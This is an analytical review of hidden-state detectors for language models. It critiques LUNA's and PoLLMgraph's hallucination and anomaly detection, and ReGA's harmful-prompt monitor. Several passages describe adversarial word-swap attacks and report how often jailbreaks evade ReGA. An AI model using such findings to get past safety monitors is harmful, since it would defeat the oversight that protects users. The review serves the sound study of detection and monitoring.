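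*Concrete examples*, a page that accompanies the paper, gives two more examples. In one, a film review is rewritten in Shakespearean style, and the language model then classifies its sentiment differently. The trace of the rewritten review moves from state 6 to state 10, and its labels decline along the way. Its final score is 0.34, compared with 0.78 for the original, so any threshold between the two would flag only the rewritten version.

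The other example is about the spacecraft in which the Soviet Union sent animals around the Moon. It seems to come from a task in which the model judges whether a sentence answers a question. The original sentence correctly names Zond 5, and the model's confidence is 1. The attack replaces words with supposed synonyms, so that the cosmonauts "presently ingeminate the exploit", and the model's confidence drops to 0. LUNA's score falls from 0.5 to 0.31, and the page marks one state on the altered text's path as anomalous.

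The arithmetic is again unclear, because averaging the labels shown doesn't reproduce both scores. The original's labels are 0.36, 0.31 and 0.92, which average 0.53, and rounding might explain the stated 0.5. The altered text's labels are 0.01 and 0.82, which average about 0.42, but its stated score is 0.31. Perhaps the examples show only some of the states, or LUNA combines the labels in a more complicated way.

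The Zond example also raises doubts about what the detector responds to. "Ingeminate" is a very rare word, and much simpler tools would also flag a text full of rare words. For instance, one could measure the probability the language model assigns to the input text, without using abstract states.

### What counts as abnormal

Both sets of inputs come from *DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad benchmark that tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The film reviews are from SST-2, a standard collection for sentiment analysis. Each of the 873 original sentences has ten altered versions:

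- One has misspellings, extra spaces and similar noise.
- One has Shakespearean word swaps, such as "doth" for "do".
- Eight are paraphrases in the style of tweets, Shakespeare, the Bible or Romantic poetry, with a mild and a strong version of each.

LUNA treats all 8,730 altered sentences as out-of-distribution, but some of them are hardly unusual. *DecodingTrust* describes the tweet style as less out-of-distribution than the others because tweets are so common online. GPT-4's accuracy was 94.4% on the original reviews, 93.8% on the misspelt ones, about 90.5% on the tweets and 83.1% on the strong Shakespearean and biblical versions. GPT-3.5 was much more sensitive, with its accuracy falling from 88.7% to 63.1% on the strong biblical version.

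A detector could therefore have an AUROC of only 0.85 and still satisfy many users. It would get that score if it ranked the seven stranger versions perfectly but treated misspellings and tweets as ordinary text, because chance would decide the remaining three tenths of the comparisons.

For the altered texts, LUNA uses 11,484 examples from AdvGLUE++. Attack programs created them by changing words in sentences from standard language tasks, searching for edits that would change a model's prediction but keep the meaning. They used five methods, ranging from typos to substitutes chosen to fit the context. In an older collection of the same kind, changing "unrelated" to "uernlated" was enough to change GPT-4's answer.

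The programs targeted Alpaca-7B, Vicuna-13B and StableVicuna-13B. LUNA's tests use Alpaca and also Llama2-7b, which wasn't a target. An attack that fools one model often fails on another. Those made against Alpaca succeeded against GPT-4 about 41% of the time on average, from 21% on film reviews to 73% on identifying duplicate questions. LUNA labels inputs by how they were made, regardless of whether they fool the model, so some of the "adversarial" inputs in the Llama2 test were probably failed attacks.

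Some of the attacks may also have changed the correct answer. On the duplicate questions altered to fool Alpaca, GPT-4 was right only 23% of the time, which is usually worse than guessing between two options. This may be because different models share the same weaknesses, or because swapping a word in one of two matching questions can easily change its meaning.

For false answers, Song and colleagues used several kinds of judge:

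| Task | Data | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions that invite common misconceptions | TruthfulQA, 817 questions in 38 categories | A version of GPT-3-13B trained to estimate truthfulness |
| Writing code | HumanEval and MBPP | Test cases, all of which the program must pass |
| Summarising code | CodeSearchNet-Java and TL-CodeSum | GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, which compares the summary with a reference |

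Alpaca and Llama2 answered the TruthfulQA questions, and CodeLlama-13b-Instruct did the programming tasks. The test cases are the most clear-cut of these standards, since a program either passes or fails. But a bug is an ordinary error, and calling it a hallucination uses the word loosely. A detector that finds buggy code might also only be finding hard problems.

### Do normal and abnormal inputs differ at all?

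Before testing LUNA as a detector, Song and colleagues checked whether transition probabilities differed between normal and abnormal cases. They used the Mann–Whitney test, which compares every normal value with every abnormal one and counts how often the normal value is higher. The p-value is the probability of getting a count at least this lopsided if the two groups did not differ. A configuration passed if its p-value was below 0.05.

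About half of the configurations passed on the film reviews and the adversarial texts. On TruthfulQA, 20% passed for Alpaca and 33% for Llama2. On the programming tasks, the pass rate ranged from 35% for TL-CodeSum to 64% for HumanEval. Only about 5% would be expected to pass by chance, so there is a real signal in every task, although many configurations miss it.

The paper also gives a p-value for one randomly chosen configuration per task. A very small p-value is weak evidence that a detector would work well, because with enough data even a tiny difference can produce one. The p-value was about 10^−194 for CodeSearchNet-Java, where LUNA's best AUROC was 0.70, and about 10^−11 for HumanEval, where the best AUROC was 0.90. The TL-CodeSum distributions looked much alike when plotted, but the p-value was still about 10^−41.

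### How well LUNA detects each problem

The main results are these, where "passed" is the share of configurations that passed the significance test:

| Task | Language model | Passed | Mean AUROC | Best AUROC | Best configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual style | Alpaca | 51% | 0.55 | 0.65 | Gaussian mixture, 200 states |
| Unusual style | Llama2 | 50% | 0.63 | 0.85 | Gaussian mixture, 200 states |
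| Adversarial text | Alpaca | 51% | 0.59 | 0.83 | Grid, 10 components |
| Adversarial text | Llama2 | 51% | 0.62 | 0.80 | Grid, 5 components |
| False answers, TruthfulQA | Alpaca | 20% | 0.67 | 0.71 | Grid, 3 components |
| False answers, TruthfulQA | Llama2 | 33% | 0.64 | 0.69 | K-means, 400 states |
| Faulty code, HumanEval | CodeLlama | 64% | 0.69 | 0.90 | K-means, 600 states |

On the other programming tasks, the best scores were 0.73 for MBPP, 0.70 for CodeSearchNet-Java and 0.74 for TL-CodeSum.

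The averages are low, and Alpaca's mean of 0.55 on the film reviews is close to chance. The Shakespearean example, with its wide gap between 0.34 and 0.78, is not typical.

Song and colleagues attribute the weak result on Alpaca to the altered reviews differing only slightly from the originals. But the best configuration reached 0.85 on Llama2 with the same reviews, so the difficulty must depend partly on the language model or on how well a given partition suits it. The Llama2 scores also varied the most, with a standard deviation of 0.11.

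No type of partition is best on every task. For adversarial texts, grids took all ten top places across the two models. The paper also favours grids for unusual style, but there they took only four of the ten top places, and a Gaussian mixture came first on both models.

### Averages over a selected group

According to the journal version, the averages cover only the configurations that passed the significance test. That selection favours LUNA more than it might seem to, because the test and the AUROC measure nearly the same thing. The Mann–Whitney count, divided by the number of pairs, is exactly an AUROC. Dropping configurations that fail the test therefore removes many of those whose AUROC would be close to 0.5. (The match is closest for the two input tasks, where the detector also uses transition probabilities. For false answers it uses state labels.)

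We can roughly correct for the failed configurations by assuming they would score 0.5. This lowers the mean for unusual style from 0.55 to about 0.53 on Alpaca and from 0.63 to 0.57 on Llama2. After the same correction, both means for adversarial texts are between 0.54 and 0.57. A detector with a randomly chosen configuration would therefore be only slightly better than guessing.

The correction may not be needed. The 2023 version reports the same mean, median and maximum for film reviews on Alpaca but describes them as covering all the configurations, so one of the two descriptions must be wrong.

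### The best of 180

The best scores have the opposite problem, since the highest of many results is likely to be inflated by luck. The size of this effect depends on the size of the test. If the film-review test used a fifth of the 873 originals and no configuration could detect anything, the best of 180 configurations would still score about 0.56. Luck of that size can't explain 0.85, or even 0.65, so some configurations do detect unusual style.

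HumanEval is much smaller, with 164 problems. If the test used a fifth of them and CodeLlama solved about half, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.69 would be about 0.09. The best of a hundred or so configurations could then score far above the average without being much better than the rest. All the configurations are tested on the same problems, which limits how much their scores can differ by chance. Still, the 0.90 is both the highest and the least reliable number in the table.

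The 0.83 on adversarial texts has a different problem, because it comes from a grid with far more cells than the data could fill. Ten components with 15 intervals each make about 577 billion cells, although the paper lists 150 billion. Even at 100 tokens each, the 11,484 texts from AdvGLUE++ could occupy at most about 1.1 million cells, or one in every 500,000.

If the activations are spread out, most new ones will land in cells that no training text has visited, and the abstract model will have no transition probabilities for them. A cell visited only once has one recorded move out, so that move gets a probability of 1. The abstract model then works more like a list of training activations than a description of typical behaviour, and a text with strange words scores badly because its activations aren't on the list.

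The grid could also fail if a few extreme activations stretch its outer limits. Nearly all the others would then fall into a handful of cells near the middle, and the huge total number of cells would be meaningless. The number of occupied cells would show which failure is happening. Du and colleagues reported that number for DeepStellar.

The follow-up experiments also tested, on Llama2 and CodeLlama, how finely to divide the space. With five components, a grid's AUROC rose as the cells got smaller, then fell quickly to 0.5 past a certain point. For both kinds of clustering, AUROC peaked at around 1,000 states and then declined. On Alpaca, four of the five best results for adversarial texts came from grids with nominally at least ten billion cells, and three of those four scored above 0.76. Either Alpaca's activations behave quite differently or the nominal number of cells is a poor guide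 to how fine a grid is.

### Choosing a configuration in advance

The gap between average and best would matter less if a designer could predict which configuration would work. To test whether this was possible, Song and colleagues calculated how closely twelve measures of an abstract model's quality tracked AUROC.

One measure, "preciseness", correlated strongly with AUROC. The correlation was between 0.81 and 1.00 across the ten combinations of task and language model, and at least 0.92 in nine of them. The paper concludes that an abstract model needs precise labels to perform well.

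The definition makes this result close to circular. Preciseness takes the true label of each test trace, subtracts the label that the abstract model assigns to it, and averages the differences:

mean of [true label − label expected from the abstract model]

Preciseness measures how wrong the detector is on the test data. A detector whose labels are nearly right will usually rank true answers above false ones, so it will usually have a high AUROC. For TruthfulQA on Llama2 and for HumanEval, even the rank correlation was 1.00, so preciseness and AUROC put every configuration in the same order. Two independent measures would rarely agree that well. Anyone with enough labelled test cases to compute preciseness could also compute the AUROC directly instead of using a proxy.

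(The formula as printed also gives an error, which should be small in a good model, whereas the paper treats higher values as better. The experiments presumably used some inverted version.)

Perplexity has a milder form of the same problem. It is high when a model assigns low probabilities to the steps of a sequence. LUNA's version compares the perplexity of normal data with that of abnormal data, so it also needs examples of both. Its correlation with AUROC was 0.90 for both input tasks on Llama2, but on Alpaca it was 0.46 for the same tasks and −0.08 for TruthfulQA.

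A designer who doesn't yet have abnormal examples needs measures that work without them:

- Succinctness divides the number of abstract states by the number of concrete ones.
- Coverage is the share of abstract states in new data that the model has never seen.
- Sensitivity is the share of activations that change state after a tiny nudge.

None of these predicted AUROC well. Their correlations with it ranged from −0.38 to 0.48, and each was positive for some tasks and negative for others. For example, having fewer states was associated with better detection of adversarial texts on Alpaca but worse detection of faulty code.

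Song and colleagues still recommend ranking the configurations by a few measures that correlate well with AUROC. For false answers, these are preciseness, perplexity, succinctness and the entropy of the labels. This procedure picked a configuration with the highest AUROC on all four programming tasks, which is unsurprising because preciseness is one of the measures.

Its other picks were less successful, and some of the numbers are inconsistent with the rest of the paper. For TruthfulQA on Llama2, the chosen configuration scored 0.65. The paper places it in the top five, but the fifth-best score in its own list is 0.68. For adversarial texts on Llama2, the chosen configuration has an AUROC of 0.85, but the highest score reported elsewhere for that task is 0.80, from a grid of the same size, so 0.80 is the better figure to use. One of the rank correlations is given as −1.23, although the lowest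 possible value is −1.

### LUNA and simpler methods

The only baseline for LUNA's detection scores is random guessing. Song and colleagues call the method effective because it is "higher than the random approach", which is a weak standard for a system with 180 configurations that took more than 1,400 hours of computation.

The paper discusses two other methods that use activations. SAPLMA trains a classifier on them to judge whether a statement is true, and inference-time intervention (ITI) shifts them in a truthful direction while the model writes. The paper concludes that LUNA is "surpassing SAPLMA and ITI", but no experiment supports this, since it never runs the three on the same data. It bases the claim on LUNA's wider range of uses and its ability to follow an answer word by word.

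LUNA covers unusual inputs, attacks and code, which neither of the other papers does. But this range comes largely from changing the labels, which is just as easy to do with a probe. A probe can learn to separate altered reviews from originals, or programs that pass their tests from programs that fail. LUNA has one clear advantage, because its transition labels need only normal inputs, while an ordinary probe needs both normal and abnormal examples. This advantage disappears for false answers, because LUNA's state labels depend on a judge's verdict for each training answer.

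A linear probe can also follow an answer word by word, since it takes one activation at a time and can score each token as soon as the model produces it. LUNA adds a record of which states tend to follow which, though its own results cast some doubt on how useful that record is. For false answers, the detector relies on the labels of the states. If it combines them without regard to order, it is a probe with a few hundred possible outputs, and the natural comparison would be a logistic regression trained on the same activations and verdicts.

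## PoLLMgraph: hallucination as a path through states

LUNA scores an answer by averaging the labels of the states it passes through. PoLLMgraph, which Zhu and colleagues published in 2024, uses much the same abstract states but multiplies probabilities. It calculates how likely the whole trace would be for a true answer and for a hallucinated one, then compares the two. Hidden Markov models did badly in LUNA but far better than plain Markov chains in PoLLMgraph, even though Derui Zhu and Lei Ma worked on both systems.

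### Two ways to score a trace

In general form, the plain Markov calculation with its two transition tables is as follows, where o(1), o(2) and so on are the abstract states in the trace and y is the label:

Pr(trace, y) = Pr(y) × Pr(o(1) | y) × Pr(o(2) | o(1), y) × … × Pr(o(n) | o(n−1), y)

Bayes' rule then turns the results for the two labels into probabilities, as in the earlier toy example.

The hidden Markov version attaches the labels later in the process:

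1. The Baum–Welch algorithm fits a single hidden Markov model to the traces without looking at the labels.
2. The Viterbi algorithm finds the most likely hidden path behind each labelled trace.
3. PoLLMgraph counts how often each hidden state s occurs in true answers and in hallucinations, which gives Pr(s | y).
4. For a new answer, it combines these shares with the emission probabilities, Pr(o | s), and applies Bayes' rule as before.

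Suppose Baum–Welch finds two hidden states in the toy model's ten traces. H1 produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and H2 with probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The Viterbi paths put 18 of the 24 tokens from true answers in H1 and 12 of the 16 tokens from false answers in H2.

In a true answer, the probability of C at any step is then 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.225. In a false answer it is 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.475. The same sum gives 0.425 and 0.275 for A, and 0.35 and 0.25 for B. For the trace ACCB:

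- True: 0.6 × 0.425 × 0.225 × 0.225 × 0.35 = 0.0045
- False: 0.4 × 0.275 × 0.475 × 0.475 × 0.25 = 0.0062

The chance that the answer is true is 0.0045 / (0.0045 + 0.0062), or about 42%.

### Results with 82 labelled answers

Zhu and colleagues tested four 13-billion-parameter models of the Llama family (Llama, Alpaca, Vicuna and Llama2) and T5-11B, which uses separate networks to read the input and write the output. The questions came from TruthfulQA and the 10,000-item question-answering part of HaluEval. The models wrote their own answers, and a fine-tuned GPT-3-13B judged them. For TruthfulQA, PoLLMgraph learned from 82 labelled answers, which is 10% of the data.

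By default, PoLLMgraph keeps 1,024 PCA dimensions and uses 250 abstract states and 100 hidden states. A Gaussian mixture or a grid defines the abstract states. With these defaults, a grid with only two intervals per dimension would have about 10^308 cells, and the paper doesn't explain how to reconcile that with 250 abstract states.

These are the AUROC scores for two of the models:

| Method | Llama2-13B, TruthfulQA | Llama2-13B, HaluEval | T5-11B, TruthfulQA | T5-11B, HaluEval |
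|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA, last-token probe | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ITI, last-token probe | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Markov, grid | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Markov, Gaussian mixture | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Hidden Markov, grid | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Hidden Markov, Gaussian mixture | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

On the other three Llama-family models, the hidden Markov versions scored 0.83 to 0.86 on TruthfulQA and 0.71 to 0.75 on HaluEval. The plain Markov version did not always beat other methods that use activations, although the paper says that all its variants consistently do. With a grid, the plain version scored 0.64 on Llama-13B's answers to TruthfulQA, compared with 0.67 for SAPLMA. On Llama2-13B, reverse validation, which uses only the text, scored 0.76 on TruthfulQA and also beat the plain Markov version.

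The hidden Markov version's advantage over the probes depends heavily on how little data they had. With Alpaca-13B on TruthfulQA, Zhu and colleagues varied the share of the dataset that each method learned from:

| Method | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITI | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| SAPLMA | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| PoLLMgraph, hidden Markov | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

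The lead over SAPLMA shrinks from 0.18 to 0.05. If the last test used the remaining quarter of the questions, about 200, each score has a standard error of roughly 0.025, so even that gap could be partly luck. (The 10% scores for the probes match the paper's main results for Llama-13B and not those for Alpaca-13B, so one of the model names may be wrong.)

PoLLMgraph's own curve is surprisingly flat. If answers average 15 tokens, 82 of them contain about 1,200 activations, or five for each abstract state. The paper describes fitting its models to the labelled reference data, but a hidden Markov model of this size has nearly 35,000 free parameters, and it is hard to see how so few activations could determine them. Baum–Welch needs no labels, so PoLLMgraph could also have used unlabelled answers, but the paper doesn't say whether it did.

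### New kinds of question

PoLLMgraph does much worse on TruthfulQA question categories that are missing from its labelled data. For Llama2-13B, AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.74 when the labelled answers came from only a quarter of the categories. It was 0.76 with half of the categories and 0.84 with 90% of them.

In a second test, the detector was trained on subjects such as law, health and history, then tested on categories defined by the kind of error, such as misquotations and logical falsehoods. Scores for the named categories ranged from 0.66 to 0.75 across the four Llama-family models. The 0.88 score therefore probably comes partly from recognising familiar kinds of question. If models get most questions about one subject wrong, states that indicate the subject will also predict errors.

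Performance dropped less than one might expect when the training and test datasets differed. When trained on HaluEval and tested on Llama2-13B's answers to TruthfulQA, the hidden Markov versions scored 0.77 with a grid and 0.74 with a Gaussian mixture, while both probes scored 0.62. In the other direction, the grid version's score on HaluEval stayed at 0.72, but the Gaussian mixture version's fell to 0.64.

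The paper also scores each word of several answers by how much it contributes to classifying the answer as a hallucination. In the false answer "Barack Obama was born in Kenya", no word scores above 0.03, and PoLLMgraph classifies the answer as factual. It also wrongly flags true answers about eating watermelon seeds and Napoleon's height. Zhu and colleagues suggest that unusual combinations of words cause these false positives. A familiar falsehood may go undetected because its words often appear together, which would be a serious weakness on a benchmark made of popular misconceptions.

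### Does the order of states matter?

PoLLMgraph's prediction formula uses almost no temporal information, although Zhu and colleagues credit the method's success to using such information. The full hidden Markov formula includes Pr(s(t) | s(t−1), y), the probability of each hidden state given the previous one and the label. To simplify the calculation, Zhu and colleagues replace this with Pr(s(t) | y), which drops the previous state.

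Without that link between steps, the sum over all hidden paths splits into a separate sum for each token:

Pr(trace, y) = Pr(y) × q(o(1)) × q(o(2)) × … × q(o(n)), where q(o) = Σ Pr(s | y) × Pr(o | s), summed over the hidden states s

Although this model is meant to be richer, its score doesn't depend on the order of the tokens. In the toy example, ABCC contains the same states as ACCB, so it also gets 42%. The plain Markov version, which uses order, gave them 34% and 14%.

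Order can still matter during training, because Baum–Welch learns the hidden states from sequences and Viterbi uses the transitions between them to assign each token to a hidden state. But the rise from 0.73 to 0.88 can't come from detecting a suspicious order of states in a new answer, unless the code differs from the published formula.

A more likely explanation is that the hidden Markov version needs less labelled data. With 250 abstract states, the plain version must estimate 250 × 249 transition probabilities for each label, or 124,500 in total, from 82 answers. The hidden Markov version only has to estimate how often each of 100 hidden states occurs under each label, which takes 198 numbers. Pooling rarely visited abstract states into hidden ones could help a lot even if the order of states carried no information about truth.

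The paper includes neither of two simple experiments that would test this. One is to shuffle the tokens before fitting the hidden Markov model. The other is to drop the transitions from the plain version and count only how often each abstract state occurs in true and false answers.

### Why the result differs from LUNA's

Plain Markov chains got similar scores in the two studies. LUNA's best scores on TruthfulQA were 0.71 and 0.69, on 7-billion-parameter models, and PoLLMgraph's plain version with a Gaussian mixture scored 0.71 to 0.73. The studies' results differ on what a hidden Markov model adds.

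Size is unlikely to be the reason, because one of LUNA's configurations has 1,024 PCA dimensions, 200 clusters and 100 hidden states, which is very close to PoLLMgraph's defaults. Both studies also used a fine-tuned GPT-3 model as the judge.

Song and colleagues take the plain mean of the labels, which gives every state in the trace equal weight. PoLLMgraph instead multiplies probabilities, so one very informative state can determine the result. Suppose true and false answers are equally common overall. Nine tokens of an answer pass through states that are equally common in both, and the tenth passes through a state that is 99 times as common in false answers. The mean label is (9 × 0.5 + 0.01) / 10 = 0.45, which is close to the neutral value of 0.5. Multiplying the probabilities gives a 1% chance that the answer is true.

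This would matter if hallucinations usually show up in a few tokens, such as a name or a date. It may not be the whole explanation, because PoLLMgraph's plain Markov version also multiplies probabilities and did only slightly better than LUNA. Perhaps the method needs both the multiplication and a small number of well-estimated labels. Song and colleagues suggested that hidden Markov models fail because they abstract twice, but PoLLMgraph also abstracts twice.

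### Later sequence methods

*HD-NDEs* (2025) treats an answer's activations as points on a continuous curve and uses neural differential equations to model how the curve develops. It argues for reading the whole sequence because a false word early in a sentence may have little effect on the last token's activations. It cites PoLLMgraph but doesn't compare against it.

To test this, the researchers asked GPT-4o to reverse the truth of short statements with as few changes as possible, for example by turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun." On statements about cities, the best sequence variant scored 0.898 for Llama-2-13B and SAPLMA scored 0.693. Across the datasets of this kind, the average gain over probes was more than 14 percentage points. (A sequence model could get some of this gain by learning that GPT-4o's rewrites contain more negations.)

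The advantage was much smaller on question answering. On TruthfulQA with Llama-2-13B, SAPLMA scored 0.863 and the best sequence variant scored 0.893. In the PoLLMgraph study, the same kind of probe as SAPLMA scored 0.67 on a model of the same size. The later test used far more training data, and its reference answers were chosen to differ as much as possible in wording, which makes them easier to tell apart.

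These comparisons show that reading more tokens can help, but not that their order matters. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026) tested order directly by shuffling the words. Its detector marks individual words as hallucinated, using features of the text and the outputs of other models instead of activations. On RAGTruth, a collection of answers based on source documents, logistic regression on each word scored 0.730 and a larger word-by-word network scored 0.765. A recurrent network scored 0.791 with the words shuffled and 0.840 with them in order, so order accounted for 4.9 of the 11 points gained over logistic regression.

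One reason is that hallucinated words come in runs. In RAGTruth, a word is hallucinated 90.2% of the time if the previous word was, and 0.6% of the time otherwise. This pattern helps a detector find where a hallucination starts and ends, but it is less obviously useful for judging an answer as a whole.

A sequence model may also add less to activations than to text features, because attention has already brought earlier context into each activation. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, compared a token-by-token probe with four sequence models on the activations of three small language models. For tokens inside a hallucination, the probe's F1 score (which balances missed cases against false alarms) was 0.80 on TinyLlama, and the sequence models scored 0.79 or 0.80. On Mistral-7B, the probe scored higher than all four.

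The sequence models were more precise than the probe about where a hallucination begins. On SmolLM2, the best sequence model was right about 54% of the starting points it marked, compared with 32% for the probe. But it found only 23% of the true starting points, while the probe found 39%, so their F1 scores were nearly equal.

### Stronger probes

The probes in the PoLLMgraph study were also not the best available, because they read only the last layer. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) tested logistic regression on the last token's activation, with a strong penalty on large weights. Across three datasets and three models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B), it averaged 0.952 at the best layer and 0.918 at the last. None of 12 more complex designs did better. *ICR Probe* (2025), which follows changes across layers instead of across tokens, scored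 only 0.578, though it was designed for answers that a model generates itself.

With 200 or fewer examples, a classifier that first compressed the activations did better than the full logistic regression. PoLLMgraph also compresses activations heavily, which may be why it did so well against probes trained on 82 answers.

Lee and colleagues used ready-made true and false answers, so their score of 0.952 isn't comparable with PoLLMgraph's 0.88 on answers that the models wrote. In a small follow-up, they took the direction separating ready-made true and false answers and applied it to a model's own answers. It scored 0.477, no better than guessing. A probe trained on generated answers might still work.

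Ready-made answers can also make the task too easy. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports that ordinary probes scored at least 0.997 on HaluEval's questions. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) scored 0.98 on HaluEval by comparing the wording of the answers, without using activations.

On freely generated answers from another collection, HaluBench, SAPLMA scored 0.911 and a new probe that tracks changes between layers scored 0.915, a negligible difference on a test set of about 100 answers. On RAGTruth, all 22 methods they tested scored between 0.43 and 0.57. The small sample may partly explain these low scores. They used only 500 answers from RAGTruth, whereas Itkin trained on about 12,800 and also gave his detector the source documents to compare against.

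## ReGA: a small abstract model for harmful prompts

LUNA's largest grids had hundreds of billions of cells. Wei and colleagues think LUNA tried to cover too much. They argue that a language model's activations vary in too many ways for one abstract model to serve every purpose, but that an abstract model of a single concept needs only the few directions relevant to it. Their system ReGA, published in July 2026, applies this idea to harmful requests and needs only 32 states.

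### Finding the directions

ReGA starts from a set of contrasting examples. The default set has 256 safe requests from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and 64 harmful ones from AdvBench, a collection of requests that a model should refuse. Each request appears once alone and once with an answer, which makes 512 safe texts and 128 harmful ones.

The language model reads each text, and ReGA records the activation h(x) at the middle layer, which is layer 16 in a model with 32. PCA then finds the eight directions, r1 to r8, along which these activations vary most. The concrete state of a text is its position along those directions:

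s(x) = (r1 · h(x), r2 · h(x), …, r8 · h(x))

PCA doesn't use the labels, so it picks up the difference between safe and harmful texts only if that difference is large in this set. Suppose that, along some direction, each group has a standard deviation of 1 and the two averages are 4 apart. With one harmful text for every four safe ones, the gap adds 0.2 × 0.8 × 4² = 2.56 to the variance, which rises from 1 to 3.56. That direction has a good chance of being among the top eight components. In a set of ordinary prompts, nearly all of them safe, its variance would stay close to 1 and PCA might drop it.

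The choice of examples therefore guides the abstraction. But the same calculation can also pick up differences between Alpaca and AdvBench other than harmfulness, such as phrasing or length.

### Scoring a text

K-means groups the 640 concrete states around 32 centres, so an abstract state contains 20 texts on average. Its score is the share of those texts that are safe:

u(i) = safe texts in state i / all texts in state i

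Because 80% of the training texts are safe, a state unrelated to harm scores about 0.8 rather than 0.5.

For transitions, ReGA assigns each token of the safe texts to its nearest centre and counts the moves:

v(i, j) = moves from i to j in safe texts / all moves out of i in safe texts

This score is calculated without any harmful texts. A move that rarely occurs in normal text counts as a warning sign, as in LUNA's detection of unusual inputs.

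Having few states makes these probabilities much easier to estimate. If the safe texts average 20 tokens, they contain nearly 10,000 transitions, or about ten for each of the 1,024 possible ones. PoLLMgraph's plain Markov version had to estimate 124,500 probabilities from its 82 answers. However, v also depends on how varied normal text is. If safe texts move from one state to ten others equally often, each of those transitions scores only 0.1, although all are normal.

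To score a new text, ReGA uses only the last m states of its trace, where the activations can draw on the most context:

p(x) = sum of the last m state scores + sum of the m − 1 transition scores between them

The default is m = 3. ReGA flags a text if its score is below a threshold. It scores a conversation twice, once on the request alone and once on the request with its answer, and uses the lower score, so a mild answer can't raise a harmful request's score.

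In a worked example on Vicuna, the state scores add up to 3.0 and the transition scores to 1.8:

p(x) = 3.0 + 1.8 = 4.8

ReGA flags the text because its total is below the threshold of 5.34. The low state scores are responsible. Five neutral states would contribute 5 × 0.8 = 4.0, and with the same transitions the total would be 5.8, which passes.

The example uses five states, although the stated default is three. With three states and two transitions, the highest possible score is 5, so a threshold of 5.34 would flag every text. Five states and four transitions allow scores up to 9. This leaves some doubt about which setting produced the main results.

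### Results on six models

The tests cover six open models first released in 2023, each with about 7 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues suggest two thresholds. The balanced one classifies the training texts most accurately. The lenient one is set at the lowest score of any safe training text, so all the safe training texts pass.

In the table, AUROC is measured on Alpaca and AdvBench texts held out from training. The last two columns give accuracy on datasets that ReGA did not train on, first at the balanced threshold and then at the lenient one.

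| Model | AUROC, prompts | AUROC, conversations | Unseen harmful texts | Unseen natural texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 0.983 | 0.984 | 94%, 93% | 96%, 98% |
| Llama 2 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 93%, 92% | 97%, 98% |
| Qwen | 0.998 | 1.000 | 100%, 93% | 91%, 99% |
| Mistral | 0.998 | 1.000 | 92%, 81% | 99%, 99% |
| Koala | 0.890 | 0.925 | 53%, 47% | 99%, 100% |
| Baichuan 2 | 0.985 | 1.000 | 91%, 91% | 99%, 99% |
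| Average | 0.975 | 0.985 | 87%, 83% | 97%, 99% |

(The held-out set must contain fewer than the 1,000 harmful texts that Wei and colleagues describe. AdvBench has only 520 harmful requests, according to *Defend LLMs Through Self-Consciousness* (2025), and ReGA trains on 64 of them.)

The results on unseen datasets are more useful because they show that ReGA learned something from AdvBench that carries over to other collections of harmful requests. However, it missed 19% of HarmBench, the hardest of these collections, at the balanced threshold and 26% at the lenient one.

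When harmful requests are rare, most alarms can be false even at false-alarm rates of 3% and 1%. If 1% of requests are harmful, about 23% of alarms would be genuine at the balanced threshold, which has the 3% rate, and about 46% at the lenient one. Individual models can do worse than the average. On Qwen, the balanced threshold caught every harmful text but flagged 19% of the requests in one natural dataset. The lenient threshold cut this to 1%.

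ReGA missed about half of the harmful texts on Koala. Wei and colleagues suggest that Koala, which is weak at reasoning, doesn't represent safety clearly enough in its activations. A neural network trained on the full middle-layer activations caught only 24% of HarmBench on Koala at the balanced threshold, which gives this explanation some support. ReGA's misses are therefore unlikely to be due only to its use of eight components or 32 states. But both methods learned from the same small set of examples, so a larger set might help both.

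### Rewritten requests and other kinds of harm

A jailbreak disguises or reframes a harmful request so that a model will comply. Across four sets of jailbreaks, ReGA caught 35% at the balanced threshold and 27% at the lenient one. On the most complex set, it caught 14% and 9%. Koala accounts for little of the low detection rate, since leaving it out raises the overall rate at the balanced threshold only to about 41%.

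Wei and colleagues describe this as useful protection. It offers some protection, but a well-trained model already refuses many plainly worded harmful requests, so a monitor is most valuable for catching disguised ones.

Detection also varied by subject. ReGA caught 76% of requests about inappropriate topics and 72% of requests for hate speech, but only 47% of requests for help with crimes and 36% of requests for advice that a model isn't qualified to give. The last figure is understandably low, because a question about medicine or law can look ordinary.

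The result for crimes is stranger. AdvBench includes many requests for help with crimes such as hacking and identity theft, so this should be one of the easier categories. Perhaps ReGA learned how AdvBench phrases these requests as well as what they ask for.

### What the abstraction adds

In an ablation, Wei and colleagues scored texts with each half of the formula separately. The average AUROC was 0.920 with state scores alone, 0.865 with transition scores alone, and at least 0.975 with the full score. Adding transition scores to state scores cut the share of wrongly ranked pairs from 8% to 2.5% or less. On Qwen, however, state scores alone did better than the full score.

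This is better evidence for transitions than the PoLLMgraph study provided, but it still doesn't show that order matters. A transition can have a high probability just because its destination is common in safe text. Replacing each transition score with the frequency of the destination state would test whether order matters. If AUROC stayed near 0.975, a list of state frequencies could replace ReGA's Markov chain.

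Wei and colleagues also compared ReGA with four other detectors. The two figures in a cell are for the balanced and lenient thresholds, and all figures are averages over the six models.

| Method | HarmBench, harmful | JailbreakBench conversations, harmful | Chat 1M, natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReGA | 81%, 74% | 89%, 84% | 97%, 98% |
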